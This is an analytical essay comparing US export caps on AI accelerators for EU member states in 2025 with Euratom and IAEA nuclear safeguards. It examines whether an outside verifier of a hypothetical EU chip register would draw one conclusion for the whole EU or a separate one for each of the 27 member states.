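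For four months in 2025, it looked as if the American rules would treat Poland and the Netherlands very differently.

### Ten favoured states and 17 with caps

On 13 January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), the framework created a worldwide licence requirement for exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of advanced chips.

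The framework exempted most deliveries to a favoured group of countries. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025) lists ten EU members in that group: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 members faced limits, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). They were Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg.

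Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) gives the cap for each country as 790 million TPP, the measure of processing performance in which an H100 scores 15,824. A government could get up to twice as much by promising to protect the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) also describes an exception for small orders. In H100s, the limits were:

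| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580 million | about 99,800 |

The cap did not vary with a country's population, so Malta could have had roughly one H100 for every 11 people and Poland one for every 730.

The contrast with nuclear rules is striking, because the two systems put the important border in different places:

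| Journey | American uranium | American accelerators under the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam to Rotterdam | No US consent | Normally exempt |
| Amsterdam to Berlin | No US consent | Normally exempt |
| Amsterdam to Warsaw | No US consent | Licence, counted against Poland's cap unless the order was small |
| Amsterdam to Oslo | US consent, sometimes given in advance | Normally exempt |

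On the day of publication, the Commission objected in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* to limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies". It argued that selling to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

In a question to the Commission, members of the European Parliament said the US decision put member states into different tiers and challenged the functioning of the single market. A Dutch dealer could have supplied a customer in Berlin freely but would have had to refuse the same order from Warsaw. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) also objected to the unequal treatment. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the rules would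 discourage leading companies from building data centres in the capped countries and could cause tension within the EU.

The caps never took full effect. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and two days before that date the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement. (Withdrawal on paper took longer. A copy of the regulations checked on 28 July still included the list of favoured countries.)

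### How anyone could have enforced a Polish cap

A cap is easiest to enforce when the chips first leave the manufacturer. An exporter in Taiwan or the United States applies for a licence to supply a Polish company, and BIS adds the order to Poland's total. According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS published a dashboard in January 2025 showing each country's allowance and the processing power it had licensed so far.

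The dashboard would have counted permissions, although the rule used the term "installed base". BIS's page doesn't mention subtracting accelerators that later left a country. If a Polish company had received 10,000 licensed H100s and then moved them to Germany, the dashboard could have kept counting them as Polish. A count based on receipts and shipments would have recorded the move.

The Dutch route would have been harder to police. A dealer in Amsterdam could have imported any number of accelerators under the exemption for favoured countries, then sent some to Warsaw by lorry. American law would have required a licence for the second shipment if it exceeded the small-order limit, but the lorry would not have passed through customs. BIS would have had to rely on the dealer's honesty, the manufacturer's sales contracts, tips and occasional visits.

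The Dutch government could hardly have blocked shipments of servers to Poland once Poland had reached an American limit. EU law prohibits quantitative restrictions on trade between member states, with narrow exceptions such as public security, and blocking the servers for that reason would have been exactly the kind of internal barrier that the single market abolished.

Even an honest count would have been complicated, because several kinds of chips didn't use up the cap:

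- The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) exempted small orders from it. Thirty Polish buyers with 1,700 H100s each could have acquired 51,000 in a year, more than the country's entire allowance.
- Data-centre companies that passed an American security review could become "validated end users". BIS gave them separate allowances or, if their headquarters were in a favoured country, limited the share of their computing power that they could place elsewhere.

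If Poland had had 60,000 H100s, of which 20,000 belonged to validated companies and 5,000 came from small orders, only the other 35,000 would have counted toward its cap, and Poland would have been well below it. Somebody looking at a rack in Warsaw couldn't have told which chips counted. To enforce the cap inside the EU, BIS would have needed a label on every accelerator showing how it had been licensed, much like an obligation code.

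If a validated company had then sold its 20,000 accelerators to an ordinary Polish firm, the total under the cap might have risen to 55,000 even though no chips had moved. It is unclear whether the sale would have counted against Poland's allowance, because it would have been an in-country transfer and BIS's page refers only to counting exports and re-exports.

An EU register could have made such a cap much easier to enforce, since it would record how many accelerators were in each account area and could total the Polish ones in seconds. Before agreeing to join, Polish officials would have good reason to ask who could see that total.

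### What replaced the caps

In a joint statement on trade with the United States on 21 August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, to stop the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

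At about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s, $40 billion would buy roughly 1.28 million accelerators. The basic caps for all 17 countries totalled about 850,000. The purchases are a statement of intent, and the Commission can't order private companies to buy chips. But the statement covers the EU as a whole, without separating favoured members from the rest.

The statement also leaves the hardest part, the security requirements, for later. They could include checks on customers, protection of large data centres or a record of where the chips are. The two sides appear not to have published an agreed list. The statement doesn't mention a register, but one would be an obvious candidate for such a list.

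A later American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster reported that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they couldn't import. Data centres in Poland and the Netherlands would both have to consider whether they supply that much computing power to Chinese companies.

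No later American rule appears to have brought back separate limits for member states. The remote-access rule still creates a problem for an EU register, because a chip can apparently come under the licence requirement without moving or changing owner. A Warsaw cloud company might rent its servers to a Polish bank in October and to a Chinese AI company in December. The register would list 1,024 accelerators for the company in both months, but it wouldn't contain the customer contracts that show who rented them.

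### An obligation code for accelerators

Nobody seems to have proposed an obligation code for chips, but one might work as follows. The supplier would notify the register of the chips' serial numbers before delivery, and the register would confirm receipt. The chips would then carry an American code wherever they went in the EU. Euratom and the United States exchange similar notices to bring nuclear material under their agreement.

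When the Dutch seller sent 1,024 H100s to Poland, both companies would include the code in their reports, and nobody would need to ask the US government for consent. If the Polish buyer wanted to export the chips to Kazakhstan, the register would not issue an export number until the Commission confirmed that any necessary American consent had arrived. Article 23 of the 2025 Euratom regulation already blocks nuclear transfers in this way.

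The code could be short, with the conditions kept in a separate list. If the United States changed a condition, the register's staff could then edit the list once instead of relabelling a million accelerators. This would matter because American chip rules change quickly. The diffusion framework lasted four months, whereas the nuclear agreement ran for 30 years before it first came up for renewal. Chips might also need more than one code, since Taiwan or another country could set its own conditions.

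Different conditions would require different checks:

| Illustrative condition | Who could check it | Would the register be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| No export from the EU without any required US consent | Customs and the register's staff | Mostly, if the chips are registered |
| No significant computing power for Chinese companies | Auditors with access to cloud contracts | No |
| Good security at large data centres | Inspectors | No, but it would show which sites to visit |

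The nuclear agreement applies American conditions to the original uranium and also to plutonium that a reactor produces from it. Copying this feature for chips would be unwise. The nearest equivalent would be to apply conditions to AI models trained on American accelerators, which would cover most large European models. Such a demand is plausible, because the diffusion framework added controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models. A code that covered only hardware would be much easier for European developers to accept.

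### What Washington would want in return

The United States accepts free movement of its uranium inside Euratom partly because it trusts the safeguards there. In the 1996 agreement it recognised the "unique role and importance" of Euratom's system, which had been operating for decades. An EU chip register would start with no such record. American officials would probably want a few years of matched transfers and physical counts before they gave up the option of treating member states differently.

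The United States would also want reliable control at the EU's outer border. Because goods move freely inside the EU, a smuggler can export from the member state with the weakest checks. National authorities still issue most of the licences under the EU's dual-use regulation, so they could interpret a single American condition in up to 27 different ways. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that a more unified approach to export controls would strengthen Europe's position. Such an approach may be nearly essential for an obligation code.

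The nuclear agreement has another incentive that suits chips well. If one member state commits a serious violation, the United States may stop cooperating with the whole Community, but the parties must first consult and allow time to fix the problem. A similar rule for accelerators would give Germany a strong reason to care about lax licensing in another member state. Cutting off all 27 countries would be harsh on companies that had done nothing wrong, so the rule should apply only to failures by governments, not to a crate missing from one warehouse.

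A one-page annual total would almost certainly not satisfy the US government. American agencies could defend it for uranium because the IAEA was inspecting the same plants, but nobody does this for chips. A reasonable offer might be quarterly EU totals for each model, plus the serial numbers of accelerators that had left the EU or gone missing, so that customs officers in other countries could look for them. The Commission could share details about a particular site when American officials had a specific reason to ask.

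American officials would probably ask for visits too. GAO found that the nuclear agreements gave the United States no specific right to check the security of its material abroad, so American teams went only where the host country let them. They made 55 visits worldwide between 1994 and 2010 and found that sites met international security guidelines only about half the time. Joint visits with EU inspectors would give American officials some first-hand evidence without letting them inspect European companies on their own.

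In exchange, the EU could ask for predictable deliveries. In letters attached to the nuclear agreement, Euratom and the United States agreed that authorities should generally issue export licences within two months and explain any delay. Chip buyers might value a promise like that more than a higher cap, since a data centre is expensive and can't be used without its accelerators.

Even a well-run obligation code would serve only some of the diffusion framework's aims. It could help stop chips from reaching China. But the White House also said that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology", and a code that lets companies put any number of accelerators in Poland does nothing to keep them in America. Country caps also let Washington bargain with individual governments, because each could double its allowance by making promises. An administration that wanted to keep accelerators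 in America or to bargain in this way might still prefer the caps, even if the EU's register were perfect.

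## How nuclear conclusions are drawn for the EU and for each state

The American government accepts a single total for its uranium across the whole Community, partly because the IAEA inspects the same plants. The IAEA also keeps a combined inventory for the 26 EU states without nuclear weapons. But it publishes its main conclusions country by country, so Poland and the Netherlands, for example, each get their own.

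### Three levels in one agreement

The Community's 1973 agreement with the IAEA covers three levels, which are easy to confuse:

| Level | Articles | What the IAEA does |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 30 | States how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area |
| Group | 41 and 90 | Keeps one inventory for all the states without nuclear weapons, and reports to the Community |
| State | 1, 18 and 19 | Checks each government's promise, and may hold that government to it |

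Under Article 30, the "technical conclusion" of the IAEA's work is the area statement, which must give the amount unaccounted for over a period and the limits of accuracy. For the invented Dutch fuel plant, the IAEA might report that 1.5 kg of uranium was unaccounted for, give or take 4 kg, and this result would apply only to that plant.

Article 41 requires a "unified inventory of all nuclear material in the States". The IAEA's model agreement for a single country also uses the word "unified", to mean that the inventory includes all material regardless of origin. The Community's negotiators changed "the State" to "the States", which produced one inventory for the whole group.

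The change also affects other articles. The Centre for International Law's text defines a "domestic" shipment as one "within the States", so uranium going from the Netherlands to Spain counts as domestic. Article 37 lets the IAEA exempt small quantities from safeguards, such as up to one kilogram of plutonium. A country with its own agreement gets the full kilogram, but the 26 EU states share one kilogram unless the IAEA's Board of Governors raises the limit.

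Each government makes its own promise not to build nuclear weapons. In Article 1 of the safeguards agreement, "the States" accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, while in Article 3 Euratom promises to cooperate in the checks. These promises stem from the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Euratom never joined.

### Who answers for a bad result

If 20 kg of plutonium couldn't be found at a Belgian plant, Article 18 would let the Board demand urgent action from the Community or from a state, "in so far as either Party is individually concerned". The Board could turn to the Commission if the Commission were withholding the plant's accounts, or to Belgium if Belgian officials were keeping inspectors out. Spain would not be responsible in either case.

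Article 19 covers the more serious case where the IAEA can't verify that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The Board may then report the matter to the UN Security Council, but it must first give the Community or the state a reasonable chance to reassure the Board.

Euratom can also punish companies, which the IAEA cannot do. *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU* (Södersten, 2019) describes how the German fuel company ANF-Lingen mistakenly sent nuclear material to its American parent company without declaring the export. Although ANF-Lingen reported the mistake as soon as it noticed, the Commission put part of its business under outside administrators for four months in 1990, and the European Court of Justice upheld the penalty.

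Södersten sees this as the main difference between the two systems. Euratom deals with operators, and the IAEA deals with states. A government stays answerable to the IAEA even if it leaves the inspecting to Euratom, as Germany and Spain do. (Sweden and Finland kept national safeguards authorities of their own.)

Euratom checks that operators use nuclear material as they declared, while the IAEA checks whether anyone has diverted it to weapons. A company could therefore break Euratom's rules by putting uranium to an undeclared civil use.

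### From declared material to whole countries

When the 1973 agreement took effect in 1977, the IAEA's conclusions mostly covered material governments had declared. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and then found problems with North Korea's first declaration, the Board decided the IAEA should also check whether declarations were complete.

According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the agency wrote its first evaluation of a whole state in 1995, its Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in 1997, and the agency drew its first "broader conclusion" in 1999.

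A broader conclusion combines two findings about one country:

1. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had diverted declared nuclear material.
2. It found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country.

The IAEA then concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". A country normally needs both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol to qualify for this conclusion. Until the IAEA has finished the wider evaluation, it concludes only that the country's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

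Finding no sign of a secret laboratory doesn't prove that there isn't one, and the IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance. Still, the conclusion affects how often the IAEA inspects. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* gives the example of a power reactor that uses low-enriched uranium. If the IAEA is satisfied that the country has no secret plant for reprocessing the used fuel, it can inspect the reactor once a year instead of four times.

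By January 2010 the IAEA and the Commission had agreed on lighter, "integrated" safeguards for every EU state that had significant nuclear activities but no nuclear weapons, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010). The IAEA applies integrated safeguards only in states for which it has drawn a broader conclusion, so it must have evaluated each of those states separately by then.

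### What the yearly statement tells us about EU members

In its annual safeguards statement, the IAEA groups countries by the kind of agreement they have and by how much its inspectors could conclude, and names them in the notes. EU members such as Germany and Poland appear individually in the same list as Japan and Canada, and the EU has no entry of its own.

For 2024, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, including Morocco for the first time. For another 61, its conclusion covered only the declared material. According to the EU (2026), the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in its statement for 2025, which the Board discussed in June 2026, while the number still under evaluation had risen to 63.

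The conclusion doesn't vary with the size of a country's nuclear industry. Estonia, which has no nuclear power station, can get the same wording as Finland, which has five power reactors. For Estonia the second finding matters much more than the first, because it has so little declared material.

France gets a narrower conclusion that does not cover the whole country, because its agreement applies only to the plants that the IAEA selects from a French list. At those plants, the IAEA checks that nobody has withdrawn material from safeguards except as the agreement allows.

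The broader conclusion depends on inspectors' access. The EU regretted that the IAEA again couldn't draw that conclusion for Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying certain declared material. The IAEA had found nothing suspicious but still reached a more limited conclusion. A government that cooperates fully can therefore miss the broader conclusion because it has lost control of part of its territory.

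### Judging a country that relies on its neighbours' plants

The IAEA plans its inspections by looking at each country's nuclear activities and abilities as a whole. It calls this the state-level concept, and calls the plan for a particular country a state-level approach. Herman Nackaerts, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, explained the change by saying that the older "one-size-fits-all approach" had put a lot of effort into countries that showed no sign of cheating, while others "were able to slip under our radar" (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

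The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes the current method:

1. Analysts list the ways in which the country could obtain material for a bomb. Each is an "acquisition path", and it may include diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one.
2. They estimate how long each path would take. Two years or less is near term, two to five years is medium term, and anything longer is long term.
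3. They set detection goals, which are higher for short paths and for sensitive steps such as enrichment.
4. They choose inspections and other checks that can meet those goals.

Consider Slovenia and the Netherlands. Slovenia has one nuclear power station, at Krško, and buys its fuel abroad. To get plutonium from the used fuel, it would first have to build a secret reprocessing plant. The Netherlands has a commercial enrichment plant at Almelo, so one path would be to enrich uranium there beyond the declared level. The second path looks shorter, so the method would set a higher detection goal for it. (The IAEA doesn't publish its analyses of individual countries, so this is only an illustration.)

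The IAEA takes imports and exports into account, but buying enriched fuel from a Dutch plant doesn't give Slovenia control of that plant, so relying on it makes Slovenia's own path to a bomb longer. The IAEA also counts a plant in the analysis of the country where it is located, regardless of who owns it. The Krško reactor and its fuel are therefore part of Slovenia's analysis, even though a Croatian utility owns half of the plant.

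The method may be weakest at detecting a project split between countries. One government could supply used fuel and another the knowledge or equipment to separate the plutonium, and each contribution might look harmless on its own. The IAEA's published description has no separate step for considering whether two countries are pooling their resources, though its analysts may well do this internally.

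Euratom affects how the IAEA works more than which countries it judges. The quality of the "State or regional system" of accounting is one of six factors the IAEA uses in planning. A good regional system can make joint inspections possible and let the IAEA rely more on the region's data, but the IAEA still has a separate evaluation team in Vienna for each country.

The revised method has changed the amount of inspection only slightly. By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied it to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of visits had stayed the same or fallen.

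### Why balances add up and absences don't

Accounts for separate areas can be added together:

Mₜ = M₁ + M₂ + … + Mₙ

M is the material unaccounted for in each area, and Mₜ is the total for all n areas. This total can be calculated for one country or for the whole group, because each area lies in only one country and all areas use the same units in their accounts. Shipments between areas cancel out, except for material still in transit.

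The uncertainty grows as well. If measurement errors in different areas are independent, the standard deviation of the total, a measure of its likely error, is:

σₜ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Suppose 25 areas handle plutonium, and each area's material balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg. Someone steals 8 kg from one of them, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb, and the other 24 balance exactly.

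| | Missing | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The area with the theft | 8 kg | 2 kg | 4.0 |
| All 25 areas together | 8 kg | 10 kg | 0.8 |

The gap is four standard deviations in the area's own account, far too large to dismiss as measurement error. In the combined account, chance alone would produce a gap of at least the same size about one time in five, so the combined total, although correct, is not a reliable way to detect the theft.

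Adding accounts together can also hide mistakes that cancel out. If a clerk books 8 kg of material to a Spanish plant when it is still at a Dutch one, the Spanish account will show a shortage and the Dutch account a surplus. Each national inspectorate would have an unexplained difference, but the group total would be correct. Only somebody who could see both accounts would quickly spot the cause, which is a good reason to have a central authority even if it doesn't draw one central conclusion.

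Undeclared activity is different because there are no accounts to add together. To look for a secret plant in Poland, inspectors use trade records, satellite images, scientific papers and visits. The Polish government has to answer their questions and give them access to sites. If they are satisfied, they have learned about places under Polish control and how openly Poland deals with them, but not whether there is a secret plant in Portugal.

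A claim that the whole group has no undeclared activity is therefore true only if it is true of all 26 countries. A secret plant in one country would make the claim false, but it would not be evidence of undeclared activity in the other 25.

A single conclusion about the whole EU would be a stronger claim than any of the 26 separate conclusions, because all 26 would have to be true at once. If analysts were 95% sure about each country and the uncertainties were independent, they could be only about 26% sure (0.95²⁶) about all of them. The IAEA doesn't publish such percentages, and its real confidence in most EU members is presumably much higher than 95%.

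### One region or 26 states?

Nobody seems to have formally proposed that the IAEA replace its separate conclusions for each state with one for the whole Euratom area. The debate has mostly been about how much weight to give Euratom's own system.

The arrangement goes back to the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Euratom's members already had inspectors and wanted to keep them. Södersten explains that some governments were unwilling to let in IAEA inspectors, especially Soviet ones. The Soviet government objected that Western allies would be inspecting themselves. Under the compromise, the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and also makes its own measurements.

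The IAEA argues for judging states separately partly on legal grounds, since each government made its own promise. The IAEA also wants to treat all countries with the same type of agreement in the same way. In 2013, Russia and some other countries worried that state-level judgements could become political. The IAEA replied that the six factors it considers for each state were technical and excluded political considerations. Special treatment for a group of friendly European states would have made that reply harder to believe.

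The EU told the Board in June 2026 that it supported the state-level concept, although it might have been expected to ask for regional treatment. It stands to gain, because the IAEA can inspect less in countries with a broader conclusion. Its support is qualified, since it also asked for more information about the approach as it develops.

Some critics think the regional system does too much. Södersten cites the legal scholar Anja Lindroos for the argument that two sets of checks seem unnecessary where the risk of a secret bomb is minimal. A European Parliament working paper made a similar argument. H. W. Schleicher defended the regional approach in the IAEA's journal in 1980, and Södersten cites the article for the view that regional safeguards can make relations between neighbours more stable. Euratom's checks also reassure the countries that supply its uranium, as they have reassured the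 American government.

The best argument for a regional assessment is probably the shared fuel cycle. Analysts who looked at the EU as one unit would be more likely to notice a project split between two countries. But they would also have to treat Slovenian used fuel and French reprocessing plants as parts of the same programme. That would make the path to a bomb look much shorter, and Slovenia might get more inspections because of plants it doesn't control.

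If the IAEA drew a single conclusion, a problem in one country would also affect the others. The IAEA would have to either withhold the conclusion from all 26 countries, which would be unfair to 25 of them, or approve the group and overlook the problem. Separate conclusions avoid this choice and seem better, as long as analysts still compare findings across countries.

### Taking Britain out

Britain's departure from Euratom tested the system. *BREXATOM* (2019) recounts how the government announced in a single letter that it would leave both the EU and Euratom. Britain stopped being a member of both on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules continued to apply there until the end of that year.

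Separating the accounts was the easy part. Each British area already had its own code, so the Commission could identify the British stock without measuring every container again. Replacing everything else took several years of preparation:

- Britain signed a new safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 2018, because Euratom was a party to the old ones.
- Parliament passed a Nuclear Safeguards Act, and the nuclear regulator, the ONR, hired inspectors and built a national accounting system.
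- The government negotiated nuclear cooperation agreements with suppliers such as the United States, Canada and Australia.
- Britain took over Euratom's legal ownership of certain nuclear materials, and the Commission's safeguards equipment at British sites.
- Britain and Euratom signed a cooperation agreement of their own, since they were now foreign suppliers to each other.

The agreement with the IAEA didn't replace everything Euratom had done. Britain has nuclear weapons, so the IAEA inspects only selected British plants, whereas Euratom had covered all civil material. The government meant the new national system to fill this gap. Before Britain left the EU, Södersten expected that leaving would reduce safeguards in Britain unless the country stayed in Euratom. She thought partial membership was legally possible but preferred a complete exit.

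Shipments to and from the EU also changed category. Here is how the Dutch plant would have reported uranium sent to three customers:

| Destination | Euratom code in 2020 | Euratom code from 2021 | Has it left "the States" under the 1973 agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | SD (within the EU) | SD | No |
| France | SD | SD | Yes |
| Britain | SD | SF (export) | Yes, in both years |

The last column shows the limits of the test. Britain, like France, had never been one of "the States", so its material had never been in the unified inventory and the IAEA didn't have to divide that inventory. The IAEA had always drawn a separate conclusion for Britain. Most of the reclassification was in Euratom's books. It also affected supplier conditions, because American uranium sent from the Netherlands to Britain now counted as going to a third country.

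If Finland left, the IAEA would have to take Finnish material out of the unified inventory, and shipments between Finland and Sweden would change from domestic transfers to exports. Finland had its own agreement with the IAEA before joining the EU, and Article 23 only suspended it, so Finland might be able to revive it. Finland also has a national authority that could take over the accounts. Germany would find leaving harder because it has no such agreement to revive and has left inspections to Euratom.

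Neither country would need a new kind of conclusion. The IAEA already evaluates each of them by name.

### Argentina and Brazil check each other

Other regions have considered their own nuclear controls. In a doctoral thesis, Ozga (2001) found that governments negotiating them often gave up useful measures to protect their economic and political sovereignty. Argentina and Brazil went further than most. They had run rival nuclear programmes, including secret work under military governments, but in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC. An agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA took effect in 1994.

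ABACC keeps common accounts, much as the Commission does. But its Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check each other's plants, whereas a Euratom inspector may work in their own country. This weakens the "self-inspection" objection for ABACC, although two friendly governments could still agree to overlook something.

The IAEA nevertheless judges Argentina and Brazil separately. Neither had an Additional Protocol in force in 2025, so the IAEA could conclude only that their declared material had remained in peaceful activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates the export rules of countries that supply nuclear technology, has given the regional system more weight. In 2011 it agreed to accept a regional arrangement like ABACC's for the time being when a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology has no Additional Protocol.

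## One conclusion or twenty-seven for AI chips

The IAEA draws a separate conclusion about each EU state, even though Euratom keeps the accounts for all of them. An outside verifier of an EU chip register would likewise have to choose between drawing one conclusion for the whole EU and one for each of its 27 states. The verifier might be an international body created by an AI treaty, or the American government checking the conditions on its exports. Nobody appears to have published a proposal on this choice, so any design for chips is illustrative.

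### Adding up the member states

The formula for the book inventory of one account area, B = P₀ + R − S + C, also works for a whole country. P₀ is still the last count and C the net effect of other changes, but R and S now cover only receipts from other member states and shipments to them. In the sum for all 27 states, a chip that went from the Netherlands to Poland appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. Only the chips still on the road (T) fail to cancel. If none were on the road at the last count:

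ΣB = ΣP₀ + ΣC − T

Here is an invented year for three countries that trade only with one another and with the world outside the EU:

| Accelerators | Netherlands | Germany | Poland | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last count | 200,000 | 400,000 | 50,000 | 650,000 |
| Imports from outside the EU | +60,000 | +80,000 | 0 | +140,000 |
| Exports and destruction | −5,000 | −10,000 | −1,000 | −16,000 |
| Received from the other two | +10,000 | +30,000 | +39,000 | +79,000 |
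| Shipped to the other two | −50,000 | −25,000 | −5,000 | −80,000 |
| Book inventory | 215,000 | 475,000 | 83,000 | 773,000 |

The three countries should have 650,000 + 140,000 − 16,000 = 774,000 accelerators. Their books add up to 773,000, and the other 1,000 are in transit.

Booking errors between states also cancel out, as they do in nuclear accounts. If a company books 4,000 accelerators to its German site when they went to its Polish one, the next count will show Germany 4,000 short and Poland 4,000 over, but the EU total will still be right.

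The EU total is still correct if a chip is recorded in the wrong member state, but not if it is wrongly recorded as inside or outside the EU. If 4,000 accelerators are exported from the EU without being reported, the EU balance is wrong by 4,000, and so is the balance of the member state they left.

### Six thousand missing, six thousand extra

The same cancelling can hide a serious problem. If Poland is 6,000 accelerators short and Spain has 6,000 too many, the EU balance is zero. A verifier who saw only that figure would see no discrepancy to ask about, although 6,000 H100s in servers cost nearly $190 million in 2025.

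Several quite different stories fit these numbers:

| What happened | Do the extra chips in Spain match the ones missing from Poland? |
|---|---|
| A company moved servers between its own sites and forgot to report it | Yes |
| A clerk entered the wrong account area | Yes |
| A company secretly gathered chips in Spain to build an undeclared cluster | Yes |
| A Polish dealer smuggled 6,000 chips out of the EU, and a Spanish firm bought 6,000 that nobody had registered | No |
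| A smuggler sold the Polish chips abroad and put replicas with copied labels in Spain | The labels match, but the replicas can't sign a random number |

Only the first two are innocent. Serial numbers distinguish the two unrelated crimes from a forgotten report, which no one could do with 6,000 kg of uranium powder. They can't distinguish the forgotten report from the undeclared cluster, because those two differ in intent.

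An EU-level finding could avoid most of this trouble by reporting missing and unexpected chips separately. If 6,000 chips were missing, 6,000 were unexpected, and 5,990 were on both lists, the net figure would be zero, but a verifier with both lists could see that 10 missing chips and 10 unexpected ones were still unexplained. The netting problem comes mainly from subtracting one list from the other, which a verifier judging the whole EU wouldn't have to do.

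But an outside verifier who receives only the summary has to trust the EU's matching. American export records wouldn't be much of a check because, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, they show cumulative shipments rather than how many chips are at a site today.

### What twenty-seven findings would cost

In a register of a million accelerators with 1% missing, about 300 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of choosing at least one of the missing chips. To be equally sure about every member state, they would need about 300 checks in each, or up to about 8,100 altogether. Small stocks need fewer:

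| Accelerators in the state | 1% of them | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 200 | 2 | 155 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 298 |

Whether 8,100 checks are a lot depends on how inspectors do them. Software could send that many remote queries in an afternoon. If a team can check 100 accelerators a day by hand, 300 take it three days and 8,100 take it 81, before any travel. Random return requests, in which the owner sends a chip to a nearby office, would be hardest to expand. Data centres with a million accelerators replace about 4,500 a year, so 8,100 requests would nearly triple the number that technicians pull out. (Avellar and Grunewald suggest lending owners a spare chip in the meantime, which would reduce the disruption but not the work.)

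The larger number of checks also makes it easier to detect losses in a small country. If Estonia had 2,000 accelerators and lost them all, that would be 0.2% of the EU's million, and 300 checks spread across the EU would have only about a 45% chance of finding any of them missing. A verifier worried about large amounts of computing power might accept that risk, but one that had promised a conclusion about Estonia could not.

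More findings also mean more false alarms. If each state's annual finding has a 5% chance of being a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one among the 27 is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. In about three years out of four, at least one government would have to explain a loss that hadn't happened.

The verifier could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm. Cutting each state's false-alarm rate to about 0.19% would bring the combined chance of a false alarm back to 5%, but inspectors would then dismiss more real losses. A second check is a better remedy for accelerators, because someone can go back and look for them. If that check failed to clear only 5% of the false alarms, each state's rate would fall to 0.25% and the combined chance to about 6.5%. The second check has to use a different method, since a repeated query over the same broken connection would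 fail again.

The burden therefore favors using remote checks where possible and following up alarms before publishing them, but it's a fairly weak reason to give up findings on individual states altogether.

### The case for one EU finding

Accelerators can move from Poland to Germany overnight, and EU law normally forbids the Polish government to stop them. It would therefore be unfair to hold Poland to a national quota. But a finding about Poland only has to establish whether the accelerators listed in Polish accounts are there, and Polish police, courts and licensing officials can act if any are missing.

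A single register would also give every chip holder the same forms and definitions. But the same software could add up the accounts for one country, so findings about individual member states would become easier to produce too.

Confidentiality is a more serious argument, since a small country's total can reveal one company's stock, but a verifier can judge a country without publishing its figures. Article 6 of the 1973 nuclear agreement, in the Centre for International Law's text, bars the IAEA from passing what it learns to any other state. The IAEA can publish even summaries only if its Board approves and the states or the Community, whichever the information concerns, consent. A chip verifier could similarly report in one line that it had found no unexplained shortage in Malta.

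The argument from confidentiality depends a lot on who is checking, because the verifier's staff would still have to see the Maltese accounts. That might be acceptable if they worked for an international body with rules like the IAEA's. If they worked for the US Commerce Department, European companies would have good reason to object, because some of their main competitors are American.

### The case for a finding on each state

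Treaties bind the governments that sign them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party duties, including continuous on-site verification of how the chips in declared clusters are used. But the EU can also be a party to treaties, and states that make separate promises can sometimes be checked together. According to a recital in the nuclear agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states make safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States".

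A government's capabilities matter more than the agreements it signs. A government can lawfully take over a data centre, and its security services could hide one. The Commission has no police or army, so a verifier that relied only on the Commission's records would depend on an institution with little power over the people the verifier most needs to watch.

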